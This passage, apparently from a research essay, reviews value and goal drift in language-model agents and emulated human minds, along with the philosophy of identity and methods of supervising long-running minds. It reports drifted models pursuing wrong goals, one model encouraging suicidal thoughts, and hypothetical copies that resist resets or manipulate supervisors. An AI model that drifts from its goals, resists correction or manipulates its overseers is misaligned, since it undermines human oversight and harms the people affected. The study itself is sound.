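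Newer models resist direct pressure far better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the 30-step pressure test with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found practically no drift in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then asked the newer models to take over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini after that model had drifted. Over the next ten steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B mostly continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal in this test, and only GPT-5.1 also did so in the hardest test of changing course.

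A clearer system prompt helped GPT-5-mini greatly but most other models only slightly or not at all. A model's tendency to obey the system prompt over a contradictory user message did not predict whether it would resist drift. In a simulated emergency room, the effect of a predecessor's record depended heavily on the setting.

Asking an agent about its goal would catch some of these failures. In the 2025 tests, agents that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal when asked. In the 2026 tests, however, several models identified the right goal and invested new money correctly but still kept the wrong shares. An emulation could similarly describe its purpose correctly while continuing a policy that no longer served that purpose.

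### Directions inside a model that track its character

Researchers can also look for drift in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing text. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in these activations that correspond to character traits. Researchers can monitor the activations along such a direction, or shift them along it to strengthen or weaken the trait.

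Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used similar methods to test how firmly Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B hold their default character. They asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it indicates how closely the model is keeping to its default character.

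The researchers ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with coding or writing. They drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The models were therefore responding mostly to that message rather than accumulating change, although the user's messages depended on the earlier conversation.

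Lu and colleagues corrected the drift with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

if position < minimum, new activation = old activation + (minimum − position) × direction

If the minimum is 5 and the model's position is 2, the method adds 3 units in the assistant's direction, but it makes no change if the position is already 6. On prompts designed to make a model adopt a harmful character, the method cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without reducing the model's scores on four tests of ability.

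However, distance from the usual character is only a rough warning sign. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. This correction would also be counterproductive for a model imitating a particular person, because it would pull the model back towards the assistant. Engineers would need to find a direction for that person, and the twin studies suggest that models often represent individuals too weakly to provide a good one.

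### Thousands of steps and stored memories

Programmers now run sessions far longer than fifteen turns. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from programmers and other users of coding agents. They used one with 9,643 agent steps to test 23 models. At 12 points in the session, they copied the conversation, asked the model a few unrelated questions in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the questions didn't affect the original session. Another model scored the answers from 0 (out of character) to 3 (fully like an assistant).

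In 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.3 points lower after real work than after an equal amount of meaningless filler. For example, a model that would normally say it had no preferences might name Python as one. In the larger set of sessions, the change appeared within the first tenth of the session and then shrank slightly. Summarising the earlier text, which happened 169 times, made almost no difference. Excerpts from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be real work in general rather than the events of a particular session.

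The size of the effect is much less certain. Across the 57 sessions, scores from five judging models differed even on its direction, and their pooled average was only about 1 percent of the scale. Measures that needed no judge, such as counts of hedging phrases, still showed a shift. The 23 models were continuing a session Claude had conducted, so the test does not show how each would change through its own work. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

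Inserting a reminder of about 78 tokens restored nearly every model's score. But the reminder described the model as an AI assistant without preferences, which practically determined the answers to some questions. On tasks with a strict output format, inserting unrelated text with the same structure worked just as well. Ding and colleagues therefore regard the reminder as a general reset rather than a cure for drift.

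An imitation that ran for subjective decades would also need memories stored outside its context, and these can cause drift too. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models notes about a user's preferences, such as impatience or a liking for low costs, then set them tasks where the preferences did not apply. The models chose worse tool settings 38 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 12 percent when the notes were neutral. For example, a note about cheap hotels might lead an agent to economise on a backup system. The researchers had refined the 105 scenarios to expose this failure, so the failure is probably rarer in ordinary use. Neither warnings in the prompt nor filters that remove irrelevant memories fully solved it.

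### Which results apply to a human-derived mind

All of these runs are short by human standards. A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 English words, which would take a person a little over eight hours to speak. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through those eight hours in 30 seconds. The studies therefore can't supply a yearly rate of drift for the formulas that extend human data to centuries.

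These tests also can't show how firmly a human character would hold. A model plays a joyful Frenchman because of a sentence in its context, and it may stop when other text outweighs that sentence. An honest person doesn't need a recent reminder to stay honest. Human values can remain fairly stable through years of arguments and distractions, so an emulation would probably resist a day of persuasion much better than the models of 2024 did. But any change could be harder to undo, because the emulation would have learned from the experience, while a fixed-weight model loses its drift when its context is deleted.

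The effects of company and precedent seem more likely to carry over to humanlike minds, because people also pick up their companions' habits and repeat their own. Suppose an emulation takes over a research project from an earlier copy that had gradually begun to skip safety tests. Its values might be intact, but it would inherit hundreds of decisions made as if skipping the tests were normal. The takeover experiments suggest that a capable successor can recognise the right goal and still fail to reverse such decisions.

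These findings apply directly to an imitation built on a language model. If its developers kept training it, loss of plasticity would be another risk. But the twin studies don't put the twin through a long session before questioning it, and the drift studies follow assistants and simple roles rather than imitations of real individuals. Researchers could combine the two by building twins from old survey answers, running them through years of simulated events, and comparing their answers with those the same people gave in later surveys. The German panel has followed people for decades, so much of the human data already exists. Even a good match would not prove that the simulated events had changed the twin, because a model trained on text about millions of lives could predict how people usually change with age.

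## When a changed mind has lost its values and when it has learned

An emulation that never changed its mind could not learn, so its operators need a way to tell drift from improvement. A change is drift if the source would not have endorsed it, but whether she would endorse it depends on how much she knows. On the day of the scan, she may reject a conclusion only because she hasn't seen the evidence for it. If she first lived through everything the emulation has experienced, she would in effect have become the emulation and would agree with it. A workable standard is whether she would endorse the change after hearing the reasons for it and how it came about, without living through it herself.

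How a change came about matters because the same new opinion can come from learning in one mind and from drift in another. Most people would accept a new view they had reached by studying evidence, but few would if they knew it came from loneliness, a wrongly set hormone level or forgetting why they held the old one.

### Three signs of drift

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman of Forethought, considers how an institution could pursue one goal for millions of years. In one scheme, the institution stores the goal as a mind, possibly an emulated person, and starts a fresh copy for each difficult case. The copy must still learn the facts of the case, which might change its values. The paper therefore proposes signs that a mind has drifted: it contradicts its stated values, an earlier version of it rejects what it has become, or its conclusions depend on the order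 in which it heard the arguments.

A judge scanned at fifty might believe that criminals deserve to suffer in proportion to their wrongs. After 400 subjective years (146 days at 1,000 times human speed), her emulation might believe that nobody deserves to suffer and that punishment is acceptable only if it prevents something worse.

Contradicting the original values is a sign of drift only if those values were so clear that any sensible listener would notice the conflict. Suppose the judge wrote before the scan that she would never punish someone she knew to be innocent. If her emulation would now jail an innocent man to stop a riot, it has drifted. But she may also have written that murderers deserve to suffer, and the emulation may now disagree. Whether this is drift depends on whether she meant it as a permanent rule or as her best opinion at the time, and people seldom say which. People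 also leave a lot out, and the judge probably never thought to promise that she wouldn't come to despise defendants.

To test for rejection, operators could start a copy of the judge from the day of the scan and give her a short, faithful summary of what her emulation now wants and why. The sign is present if she is confident that the emulation has broken a rule she never wanted broken. Disagreement alone is not enough, because the emulation may have learned something she had not. She might be surprised to hear that it gives shorter sentences because centuries of records showed that long ones did not reduce reoffending, but she could accept it. She would, however, object at once to jailing the innocent man.

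The earlier self might react in opposite ways to two accurate summaries of the same change. One might explain that the emulation gave up its belief in deserved suffering after studying the best arguments on both sides. Another might add that it did so during a century in which nobody it knew was a victim of crime. The earlier self could also be wrong. In 1750 an English court could hang a shoplifter for stealing goods worth five shillings. A judge copied then might have confidently rejected a later self who refused to hang anyone for theft, and this test would have favored his mistaken view.

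Dependence on order is easier to measure. Suppose operators start twenty copies of the fifty-year-old judge. Ten hear from victims of crime and then read the case against deserved suffering, while the other ten do the same in reverse order. If eight in each group give up the old view, the order made no difference. If two in one group and nine in the other give it up, her emulation's opinion may depend partly on what it happened to encounter first. Forethought extends this sign to dependence on any feature of the process that the mind itself considers irrelevant.

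However, ordinary people would often show this sign too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgements about them at least as much as other people's. A source could therefore show order effects on the day of the scan, so operators should look for an increase in them. Testing the whole 400 years would require each of the twenty copies to live through them, which adds up to 8,000 subjective years. Forethought acknowledges that treating human minds in such ways would raise ethical problems.

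The table applies the signs to four ways in which the emulated judge might have changed.

| Change in the judge | Contradicts a stated rule | Earlier copy rejects it | Depends on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives shorter sentences because long ones did not reduce reoffending | no | probably not | probably not |
| Would jail an innocent man to stop a riot | yes | yes | possibly |
| Stopped believing in deserved suffering because she read one side first | no, if it was only an opinion | perhaps | yes |
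| Despises defendants because of an error in a simulated hormone | no | only if the summary mentions it | no |

The hormone error is the most worrying case because it could pass all three tests. Every copy running on the faulty software would come to despise defendants, whatever the order of the arguments, and the emulation might in good faith leave its contempt out of the summary. Operators would have to look for the cause directly, for example by correcting the error in one copy and seeing whether the contempt faded.

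Saying that the judge has learned also suggests that there is something to be right about. Moral realists think there is, because they hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Forethought notes that if they are correct, institutions that pursue philosophy ambitiously might reach similar conclusions from very different starting points. Agreement among emulations of very different people would then be some evidence of learning. Agreement among copies of one judge would be much weaker evidence, because they share her blind spots. If there are no moral truths to discover, a moral view can improve only by somebody's standards, and here the relevant standards are the source's own.

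### The Russian who distrusts his later self

A source could try to settle the matter in advance by promising that her emulation will keep certain commitments. The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that such a promise would bind a much-changed mind. In *Later selves and moral principles*, he argues that psychological links are what matter in a person's identity over time (Parfit, 1973). Remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention and keeping a character trait are direct links, and Parfit calls their number and strength connectedness. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain of direct links. A woman who can't remember a day fifty years ago is still continuous with the person she was then if, on every day since, she remembered the day before.

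Parfit compares people to nations. Once historians know how the Norman Conquest changed England's people and government, they have no further fact to discover about whether the same nation survived. If people are like nations in this way, and the links between two parts of a life are weak enough, we can describe the parts as an earlier and a later self.

In Derek Parfit's best-known example, a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates and wants the peasants to have them. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and can be cancelled only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He says that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to consent. She may feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man she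 married and that the man now asking can't release her from her promise.

On this view, a changed emulation might not be bound by its source's promises. Parfit thinks it plausible that a person can bind only their present self, even if they say "I, and all my later selves". He similarly suggests that a criminal only weakly connected to his past self may deserve less punishment, as a minor accomplice would. If the emulated judge took a bribe in her tenth subjective year and was found out in her four-hundredth, less than five calendar months would have passed. The public would consider the offence recent, but by Parfit's reasoning she might deserve little or no punishment for it. He stresses that his view of identity makes such claims more plausible but does not prove them.

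Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the example is inconsistent. If one self can't bind another, the young man has no right to give away land that his later self will inherit. His wife has also had some twenty years to change, so her promise may no longer bind her. The husband has lost his ideals but kept some of his memories, traits and plans, so he may still have some right to release her from it. Beck concludes that nobody who accepted Parfit's view could sincerely make a long-term promise.

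The objection about the wife is weaker for emulations. While the judge lived 400 years, the operators who had received her promise would age 146 days and would remember it well. The objection about the land is stronger, because the source would be deciding for a mind that might live ten times as long as she had.

Parfit retold the story in 1984, and in his version, which Beck quotes, the young man asks his wife to regard the older man as his "corrupted later self". This assumes that any change in his ideals would be for the worse. Suppose he discovered that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year, and wanted to give them secure leases instead. His wife's promise would prevent him from acting on what he had learned. He could have asked her to refuse him only if he changed his mind because he had come to enjoy being rich. A source could likewise list both the causes of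 change she distrusts, such as isolation or flattery, and the conclusions she would never accept.

### Methuselah and the fading of a person

In *Survival and Identity* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis imagines the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years, losing nearly all the direct links to his past. At 200 he has hardly any memories from before the age of 70. His opinions and character at 90 have almost vanished by 220, and those he has at 220 have almost vanished by 350. Nothing dramatic ever happens to him, and he is almost the same from one day to the next.

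Lewis treats a person as a series of brief stages. According to *Lewis* (2001), a New York University handout, stages belong to one person only if each is linked to all the others, and a person is the largest such group. For illustration, Lewis supposes that the links become too weak after 137 years. Each 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life is then a different person, although the stretches overlap. By this measure, the emulated judge stopped being the same person as her source long before her 400th year, but there was no particular day when one person replaced another.

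Campbell (2001), in *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?*, considers it highly implausible that a person lasts only as long as direct psychological connections do. That view implies that one body can contain several people at once. Lewis tries to soften this implication by counting stages instead of people, but Campbell argues that his method doesn't work and leads to further absurdities. According to the standard psychological theory, an unbroken chain of connections is enough, so the 969-year-old is the same man as the boy he has forgotten. The emulated judge would also be the same person as the one she was copied from, and might well be bound by that person's promises.

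In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit takes a third position. He argues that identity is all or nothing, whereas the psychological links that matter come in degrees, even in lives of ordinary length. A person can therefore rationally care less about their distant future if few of their present hopes and ideals will survive into it. This could make it easier to find volunteers for emulation, but a source who feels little concern for a mind 400 years removed from her may agree too readily to conditions it will find unbearable.

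These arguments assume that the emulation was the same person as its source. David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, is unsure that it would be. He thinks a good enough copy of a brain would probably be conscious, but points out that an identical twin could share his organisation without being him. If a scan leaves the original Dave alive, it seems natural that the digital Dave has no claim to his house or friends. By the same reasoning, the digital Dave might not have inherited his promises.

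Operators can't wait for philosophers to agree on this, and they may not have to when deciding whether to trust a mind. Knowing whether a digital copy of the judge is really her wouldn't tell them whether it shares her refusal to punish the innocent. But testing values can't settle who owes what to whom, so a project that relies on a source's promises should ask the emulation to make them itself, and to renew them while it still remembers why it agreed.

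### Elina Makropulos and the cost of staying the same

A long-lived mind might also have reasons to change. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that, as Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin put it, living forever would necessarily be unappealing for creatures like us. His example is Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a Karel Čapek play. An elixir has kept her at age 42 for 300 years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everyone, so she refuses another dose and dies.

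Williams's argument depends on what he calls categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. These can include wanting to raise a child or finish a book, but usually not wanting a comfortable bed, which matters only if one is going to be alive anyway. Williams thinks that if a person's character stays the same, everything that could happen to someone of that character will eventually have happened, and the categorical desires will run out. If the character changes enough to prevent this, the person has no clear reason now to want that future, because it may not satisfy anything they currently care about.

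If he is right, operators can't protect a source's values for centuries just by preventing change. An emulation whose character stayed exactly the same might still become indifferent to the things it was chosen for caring about.

In *Why Immortality is Not so Bad*, Fischer (1994) replies that Williams overlooks repeatable pleasures. Some experiences are worth having only once, perhaps because the point was to prove one could do it. Others, such as good food, music and love, remain enjoyable if spaced out and mixed with different activities. Fischer also argues that a person's character can change gradually through their own experiences and choices without making the future worthless to them, as already happens in ordinary lives.

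This second reply fits a standard based on how a change came about. The young judge might not share her later self's interests but could still recognise them as hers if each had developed from the one before in ways she respected. But gradual change isn't enough, since a person can also become callous through a series of small compromises.

Makropulos is fictional, so her boredom isn't evidence of what a real mind would feel. She also outlived everyone she loved, and grief or loneliness could explain her coldness just as well as repetition. An emulation with companions running at the same speed would at least avoid outliving everyone it loved.

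### What makes someone seem like a different person

Most people seem to think that moral character matters more to a person's identity than memory, which philosophers' examples often emphasise. In five experiments, Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The Essential Moral Self*, asked people how much various changes would alter who someone is. Some participants read about a man whose brain had been partly replaced after an accident, and others imagined meeting an old friend after decades apart. Participants considered moral traits the most essential part of a person's identity. They also considered memories fairly important, especially personal and emotional ones, but gave much less weight to perception and basic mental skills.

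*Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015) found a similar pattern in real families by surveying relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease and a disease that mainly affects movement. Patients no longer seemed like the same person when their moral character had changed, whereas memory loss had no measurable effect. An emulated judge's old friends would probably still see her as the same person if she forgot her childhood but kept her conscience, but probably not if she remembered everything and had become cruel.

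These studies show what people believe about identity, and those beliefs may be wrong. People's reactions also depend on whether they approve of the change. *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (Tobia, 2015) described a man who changed from kind to cruel or from cruel to kind. Participants were more inclined to regard him as a different person when he had become worse. An operator who says that an emulation "isn't herself any more" may therefore simply dislike her new opinions. Supporters of long prison sentences might well think that the emulated judge had drifted, while opponents might think she had learned.

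### Deliberating for thousands of years

Some researchers have proposed relying on very long reflection instead of guarding against it. Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a method for working out what to value, rather than a list of values. *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a mathematical version. It starts from a precise description of one person's brain and defines the AI's goal as whatever that person would eventually decide if they could think for an enormous time in a safe, simple environment, with the help of an extremely powerful computer.

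The AI would act on its best estimate of the result of this deliberation, so nobody would have to carry it out, just as an engineer can estimate whether a bridge will stand without calculating the path of every atom. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution to controlling AI, but it shows how much authority a long-running mind could have. The proposal defines the person's final decision as correct, so if they drifted while deliberating, the AI would pursue the result of that drift.

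Such deliberation could help because people often improve their opinions by thinking longer, and no one has had time to consider every important moral question carefully. The person could also use the computer to create copies of themselves, who could divide the work and check one another's arguments. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2016) describes a scheme in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Each copy might think for only a day, so none would live long enough to drift far. But small mistakes could build up as answers passed from one copy to another, and the final answer might rest on reasoning that no single copy had seen in full.

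Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, doubts that human judgement is reliable enough for this. In *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* (2018), he suggests thinking of a human as a badly designed AI that has passed safety tests only in a narrow range of situations. Like the accountant's good record in ordinary working life, past human conduct is weak evidence about choices no human has faced. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), he adds that even an AI trying to help could corrupt people's values by accident, for example by giving them new powers or arguments faster than they could learn to handle them.

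Evidence about the effects of isolation and power partly supports this worry. A person deliberating alone for thousands of years, with an extremely powerful computer and nobody able to overrule them, would be in conditions unlike any in which people have shown good judgement. Companions might help, but they would be in the same strange conditions. A mathematician can learn from a failed proof that years of thinking were wrong, but moral reflection has no equally clear check, so someone who had made a mistake might feel as certain as someone who had made a discovery.

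Dai's argument doesn't show that the source's first opinions are safer, since they come from the same fallible mind with less thought behind them. Suppose that after 10,000 subjective years the judge concludes that all punishment is wrong, and a copy from the day of the scan is horrified. The later conclusion is the one that counts under Christiano's definition, but the copy's horror is a reason to suspect drift under Forethought's test, provided the copy is sure that the conclusion breaks a rule she never wanted broken. If the later judge can explain her reasoning in steps the copy can follow and accept, the two approaches may agree. If the explanation takes centuries to understand, the copy can only decide whether to trust the later judge.

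## Resetting, testing and supervising long-running minds

Operators could regularly reset an emulation to a saved state that is still close to its source, which would avoid the need to judge a 10,000-year-old mind. This would prevent most of the slow changes that a long run might cause. But each reset would also erase what the emulation had learned since that state was saved, and it might end the life of someone who wanted to go on living.

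### Test, save, run and replace

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how operators could copy an emulation's saved state, give the copies exhaustive psychological tests, put them in staged situations and observe their software directly, until they have a clear picture of the emulation's loyalties. Every later copy of that state starts with the same motives, so the results apply to it too. The operators could then run each working copy for a limited time, delete it before experience can change its values, and replace it with a fresh copy.

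Like Hanson's one-day spurs, such copies would also appeal to employers. Shulman points out that people work much better at some moments than at others, so an employer could save an emulation at its peak and use that state for short jobs. For a longer job, a copy would first learn what it needed to know, and the employer would then save a new snapshot and copy that.

The new snapshot would also contain any drift from the learning period. The opportunity for drift therefore depends on all the experience between the scan and the working copy, not just on how long each copy runs. If an engineer trains for 20 subjective years and her copies then work for one day each, every copy has had 20 years in which to drift. If the operators saved her each evening and started from that snapshot the next morning, the resets would remove none of the drift.

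Shulman also suggests training thousands or millions of copies in different ways and using the best performers as templates for the next generation. This could speed up drift. Suppose 1,000 copies train for a year, and chance typically shifts each one's honesty by 0.17 SD, as in the steady-decay example. If less honest copies do slightly better on the final test (a correlation of −0.2 between honesty and score), the top performer will be, on average, 0.11 SD less honest than the template. After ten generations the loss would be about 1 SD, roughly double the typical shift from chance alone. Operators would need to test each new template's values as well as its skill.

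The procedure also needs emulations that accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations who will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Some might accept deletion because they agree with Parfit that psychological links matter more than identity, and a fresh copy has nearly all of those links. Others might care about something more than their own survival. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies would carry on her projects.

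### Hanson's reply

Hanson responded in *Shulman On Superorgs* that a workforce made of brief copies of one central emulation would innovate much less. If one copy spends years on tax law and another on bridges, what they have learned may be hard to merge into a single mind. The emulation with the best average performance across many tasks may be much worse at each than a specialist. He also doubted that a large mind keeps its values in a separate part that operators could hold fixed while the rest adapted.

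Hanson thinks emulations could get most of the benefits of cooperation from property rights and contracts, without sharing values. Before being copied, an emulation could agree to the terms of the copy's life, including when it would end. Contracts are a better answer to Shulman's economic argument than to his argument about drift, because they don't keep anyone honest in matters they don't cover. But Hanson accepts that all the workers in a range of jobs might be copies of one intensively trained emulation. A project could do the same by keeping a tested snapshot for each specialism, though this would let each specialist drift during its training.

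### One mind for a thousand years, or a thousand for one

The table compares one emulation that runs for 1,000 subjective years with 1,000 copies of the same saved state that run for one year each. It uses the illustrative figures from the earlier statistical models, including a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a lasting break in character.

| | One copy for 1,000 years | 1,000 copies for one year each |
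|---|---|---|
| Calendar time at 1,000 times human speed | 1 year | 1 year in sequence, or 8.8 hours if all run at once |
| Final correlation with the source, steady decay | 0.00 | 0.985 |
| Final correlation with the source, permanent core | 0.40 | 0.984 |
| Chance of at least one break | 63% | 63% |
| Average amount of work done after a break | 368 years | 6 months |

Resetting limits the damage from a break but does not make one less likely, because the total running time is the same. If a mind that runs for 1,000 years breaks in its 200th year, it does the remaining 800 years of work with altered values, whereas a copy that runs for only one year has less than a year left when it breaks.

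These figures cover only changes that happen while the emulation runs. If the saved state already contains a fault, all 1,000 copies will have it. A weakness that appears only in a rare emergency could make every copy fail in the same way, and none would remember the previous failure.

The shorter runs also prevent work that needs many years of connected thought. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If he had been an emulation reset every year, he would have had to explain his half-formed ideas in writing to a successor who had never had them. Friendships would suffer too, because a companion who ran without resets would have to introduce herself every year to someone she had known for decades.

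Resetting a mind would erase its moral learning along with its drift. An emulated judge who had learned that long sentences did not reduce reoffending would go back to imposing them after each reset, unless somebody showed her the evidence again.

### Whether notes can carry drift

Written notes could preserve some of this learning, but reading them takes time. In a strict version of resetting, an ethical scientist returns to her saved state every subjective hour and can leave her successor only a book. At 250 words a minute, reading a 15,000-word book would take the successor's whole hour.

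Yearly resets allow more work, though not indefinitely. If each copy's notes took its successors one day to read, the 366th copy would spend its entire year reading, and the 1,000 copies would do only 183 years of work in total. Limiting each copy to 30 days of reading would leave 92 percent of each year for work. But at eight hours a day, the last copy would then have about 14 minutes to read the notes from each of its 999 predecessors.

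A copy that works from its predecessors' notes can inherit bad habits even if its values are intact, like the copy that took over a project with skipped safety tests. Suppose an engineer's first copy designs bridges to hold twice the expected load. Each successor treats the latest figure in the notes as normal and trims it by half a percent to save money. After 139 resets, the bridges would no longer hold even the expected load, although every copy started with the original engineer's caution.

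Experiments on language models suggest how this might begin. Dabas and colleagues found that software for storing an agent's memories often removed the personal context of a preference and kept it as a general instruction, so a remark that one customer was in a hurry could become a rule to work quickly. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the original description. In one run, the restoration barely moved the agent's behaviour back towards its starting point. The researchers suggest the accumulated memories as one possible explanation, which they test by comparing restored agents with and without those memories.

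An emulation could question its notes more than these models do, but it might also trust them too much because it wrote them itself. Operators could reduce the risk by giving every copy the original standards alongside the latest notes and requiring a reason for any departure from those standards. A second fresh copy that had no part in the work could check whether the reasons were good.

A copy that had come to resent being reset might deliberately leave its successor a dangerous note, such as an argument for resisting or a plan to do so. With hourly resets, 1,000 subjective years would require about 8.8 million runs. If only one run in a million produced such a note, operators should expect about nine.

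### Fresh copies as supervisors

According to Forethought, human values can shift because of hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. It suggests that these tendencies probably helped our ancestors, so the designers of an entirely new AI might be able to leave them out. An emulation, however, would inherit them. Engineers could protect it from hunger and physical ageing, but it would still face social pressure and hear new arguments.

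Digital error correction can keep a stored mind intact and ensure that the computer runs it correctly, but it cannot solve this problem, because a mind running correctly still changes as it learns. Even the concepts in which a goal is expressed may shift. An emulation that has promised to protect "people" might, after centuries among other emulations, think of them first when it hears the word. It could then neglect human beings while keeping its promise as it now understood it.

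Since constant resetting would make skilled work impossible, Forethought proposes giving the most control to minds that have changed least. For example, an engineer with 300 subjective years of experience could develop a new reactor, but a much fresher copy would have to approve each design. That copy would study the results without going as deeply into the material that might have changed the engineer.

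The supervisor could compare the engineer's goals directly with the original ones. Alternatively, a central group of copies could decide what the original goals require, and the supervisor would check only that the engineer was trying to follow that group. For complicated goals, Forethought tentatively prefers the central group, partly because an engineer who wants to follow it will ask when she is unsure. A mistake by the group would affect everybody, so Forethought suggests that several interpreters settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

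Having several minds do the same task could catch random drift. If three engineers each have an independent 5 percent chance of having drifted, the chance that at least two have is 0.7 percent. Using several minds would not help against a cause they share, such as a faulty simulated hormone.

The main difficulty is that a fresh supervisor may not understand the work. Forethought expects supervisors to prevent catastrophes, not to judge every decision correctly, so they could miss harm that builds up slowly. Its tests also rely on the tested mind typically being no more capable than the testers, but the engineer would have three centuries more practice. She once thought the same way as her supervisor, so she could also choose the arguments most likely to persuade that supervisor. Supervisors with 50 or 100 years of experience would understand more, but they would also have had more time to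 drift.

### Retraining in stages and repeated testing

Training in stages would at least keep the necessary drift small. Forethought suggests experimenting to find the smallest change that gives a trusted mind a particular skill, then testing the result before using it. If an engineer could learn reactor design in four years instead of twenty, there would be sixteen fewer years in which something else about her might change before she was copied. This works less well for skills such as good judgement, which people seem to learn from varied experience rather than a course.

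Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose a broad set of tests covering reasoning, language, movement, social understanding and personal memories. The standard of comparison is the source person, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic. Linssen and Koene regard passing such tests as necessary but not sufficient to show that an emulation is faithful.

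Linssen and Koene also expect uploading itself to alter a person's needs, goals and personality. They therefore suggest giving the first tests immediately afterwards, before the new life has had much effect. Operators looking for drift should also keep the source's test results from before the scan. Otherwise, the baseline would include any change caused by uploading.

Copies would make these comparisons far more sensitive than they are in humans. On the questionnaire from the earlier example, one person's score has to move by 1.24 SD to count as reliable change. If operators tested 25 copies of the saved state and 25 of the current mind, a difference of 0.25 SD between the two averages would count as reliable. This assumes that the copies' errors are independent, but if the mind was tired when it was copied, every copy would be tired too. Operators would therefore need snapshots from several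 days and different versions of the questions. They would also have to decide what to do with the 50 copies after the test, since each would be a person.

### The case of Emma

Bradley and Saad use a fictional emulation called Emma to examine the ethics of such methods. A company named OpenMind builds her from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her performance falls drastically if she runs for more than 100 subjective years without a reset. Bradley and Saad assume this limit, citing Hanson's book, so the story adds no evidence about when a real emulation would decline.

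OpenMind frequently returns Emma to earlier, more productive states. For many office tasks, she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. The company also erases her memory when she has behaved well, to prevent her from forming plans against it. It sometimes tricks her into thinking she has escaped, to see what she would do.

Bradley and Saad identify ten ways OpenMind probably wrongs Emma. When the company deletes a copy and leaves nothing of that person behind, it destroys somebody. It can't easily claim self-defence, because the copies pose no immediate threat and it created them knowing the risks. It also stunts Emma by restricting her ability to improve herself and change her values. Resetting the judge after a year of moral reflection would arguably wrong her in the same way, even if she felt no pain.

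OpenMind might reply that Emma's life is good overall. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. Pleasure for one copy also can't make up for harm to another. The company might also say that a less ethical rival would otherwise build emulations first. But if every company reasoned this way, they would create the race they feared.

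Bradley and Saad question whether storing each copy instead of deleting it would avoid destroying anyone. They ask how often the company should make backups and what would prevent someone from eventually deleting them. They think anyone who claims that ethical treatment is possible has a great deal to justify, even if there is just a 1 percent chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human being's. They don't claim that ethical treatment is impossible.

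### Consent to being reset

Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's consent would not settle the matter. OpenMind has shaped the values that lead her to agree, and she can't be properly informed because its tests depend on deceiving her. Her agreement at one stage also doesn't show that she would agree at the next. Some philosophers defend creating minds that sincerely want to serve, but Bradley and Saad reply that such a mind should still have the chance to reconsider its values.

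An emulation of a particular adult would be in a better position than Emma. That adult would have formed her values before she met the project, and she could refuse to take part. She could also agree to deceptive tests in general without knowing when they would happen, and her copies would remember agreeing.

A copy that accepted deletion in January might have a close friend or an unfinished book by December. Parfit's doubts about old promises barely apply after one year, since the copy is still strongly connected to the person who made the promise. Yet many people would hesitate to kill someone who begged to live, whatever she had signed. Her wish to live needn't be a sign of drift, because the person she was copied from might have felt the same in her place.

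Operators could offer the copy retirement at a slower speed and remove its authority, so that any later drift would do less harm. If costs are proportional to speed, as Hanson expects, 1,000 retired copies at human speed would together cost about as much as one worker at 1,000 times human speed. Operators could therefore afford yearly resets without killing anyone. Hourly resets would allow less drift but would be harder to carry out humanely, because 1,000 subjective years of work would leave 8.8 million retired copies, which would cost as much as nearly 8,800 workers.

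### Bad values that never change

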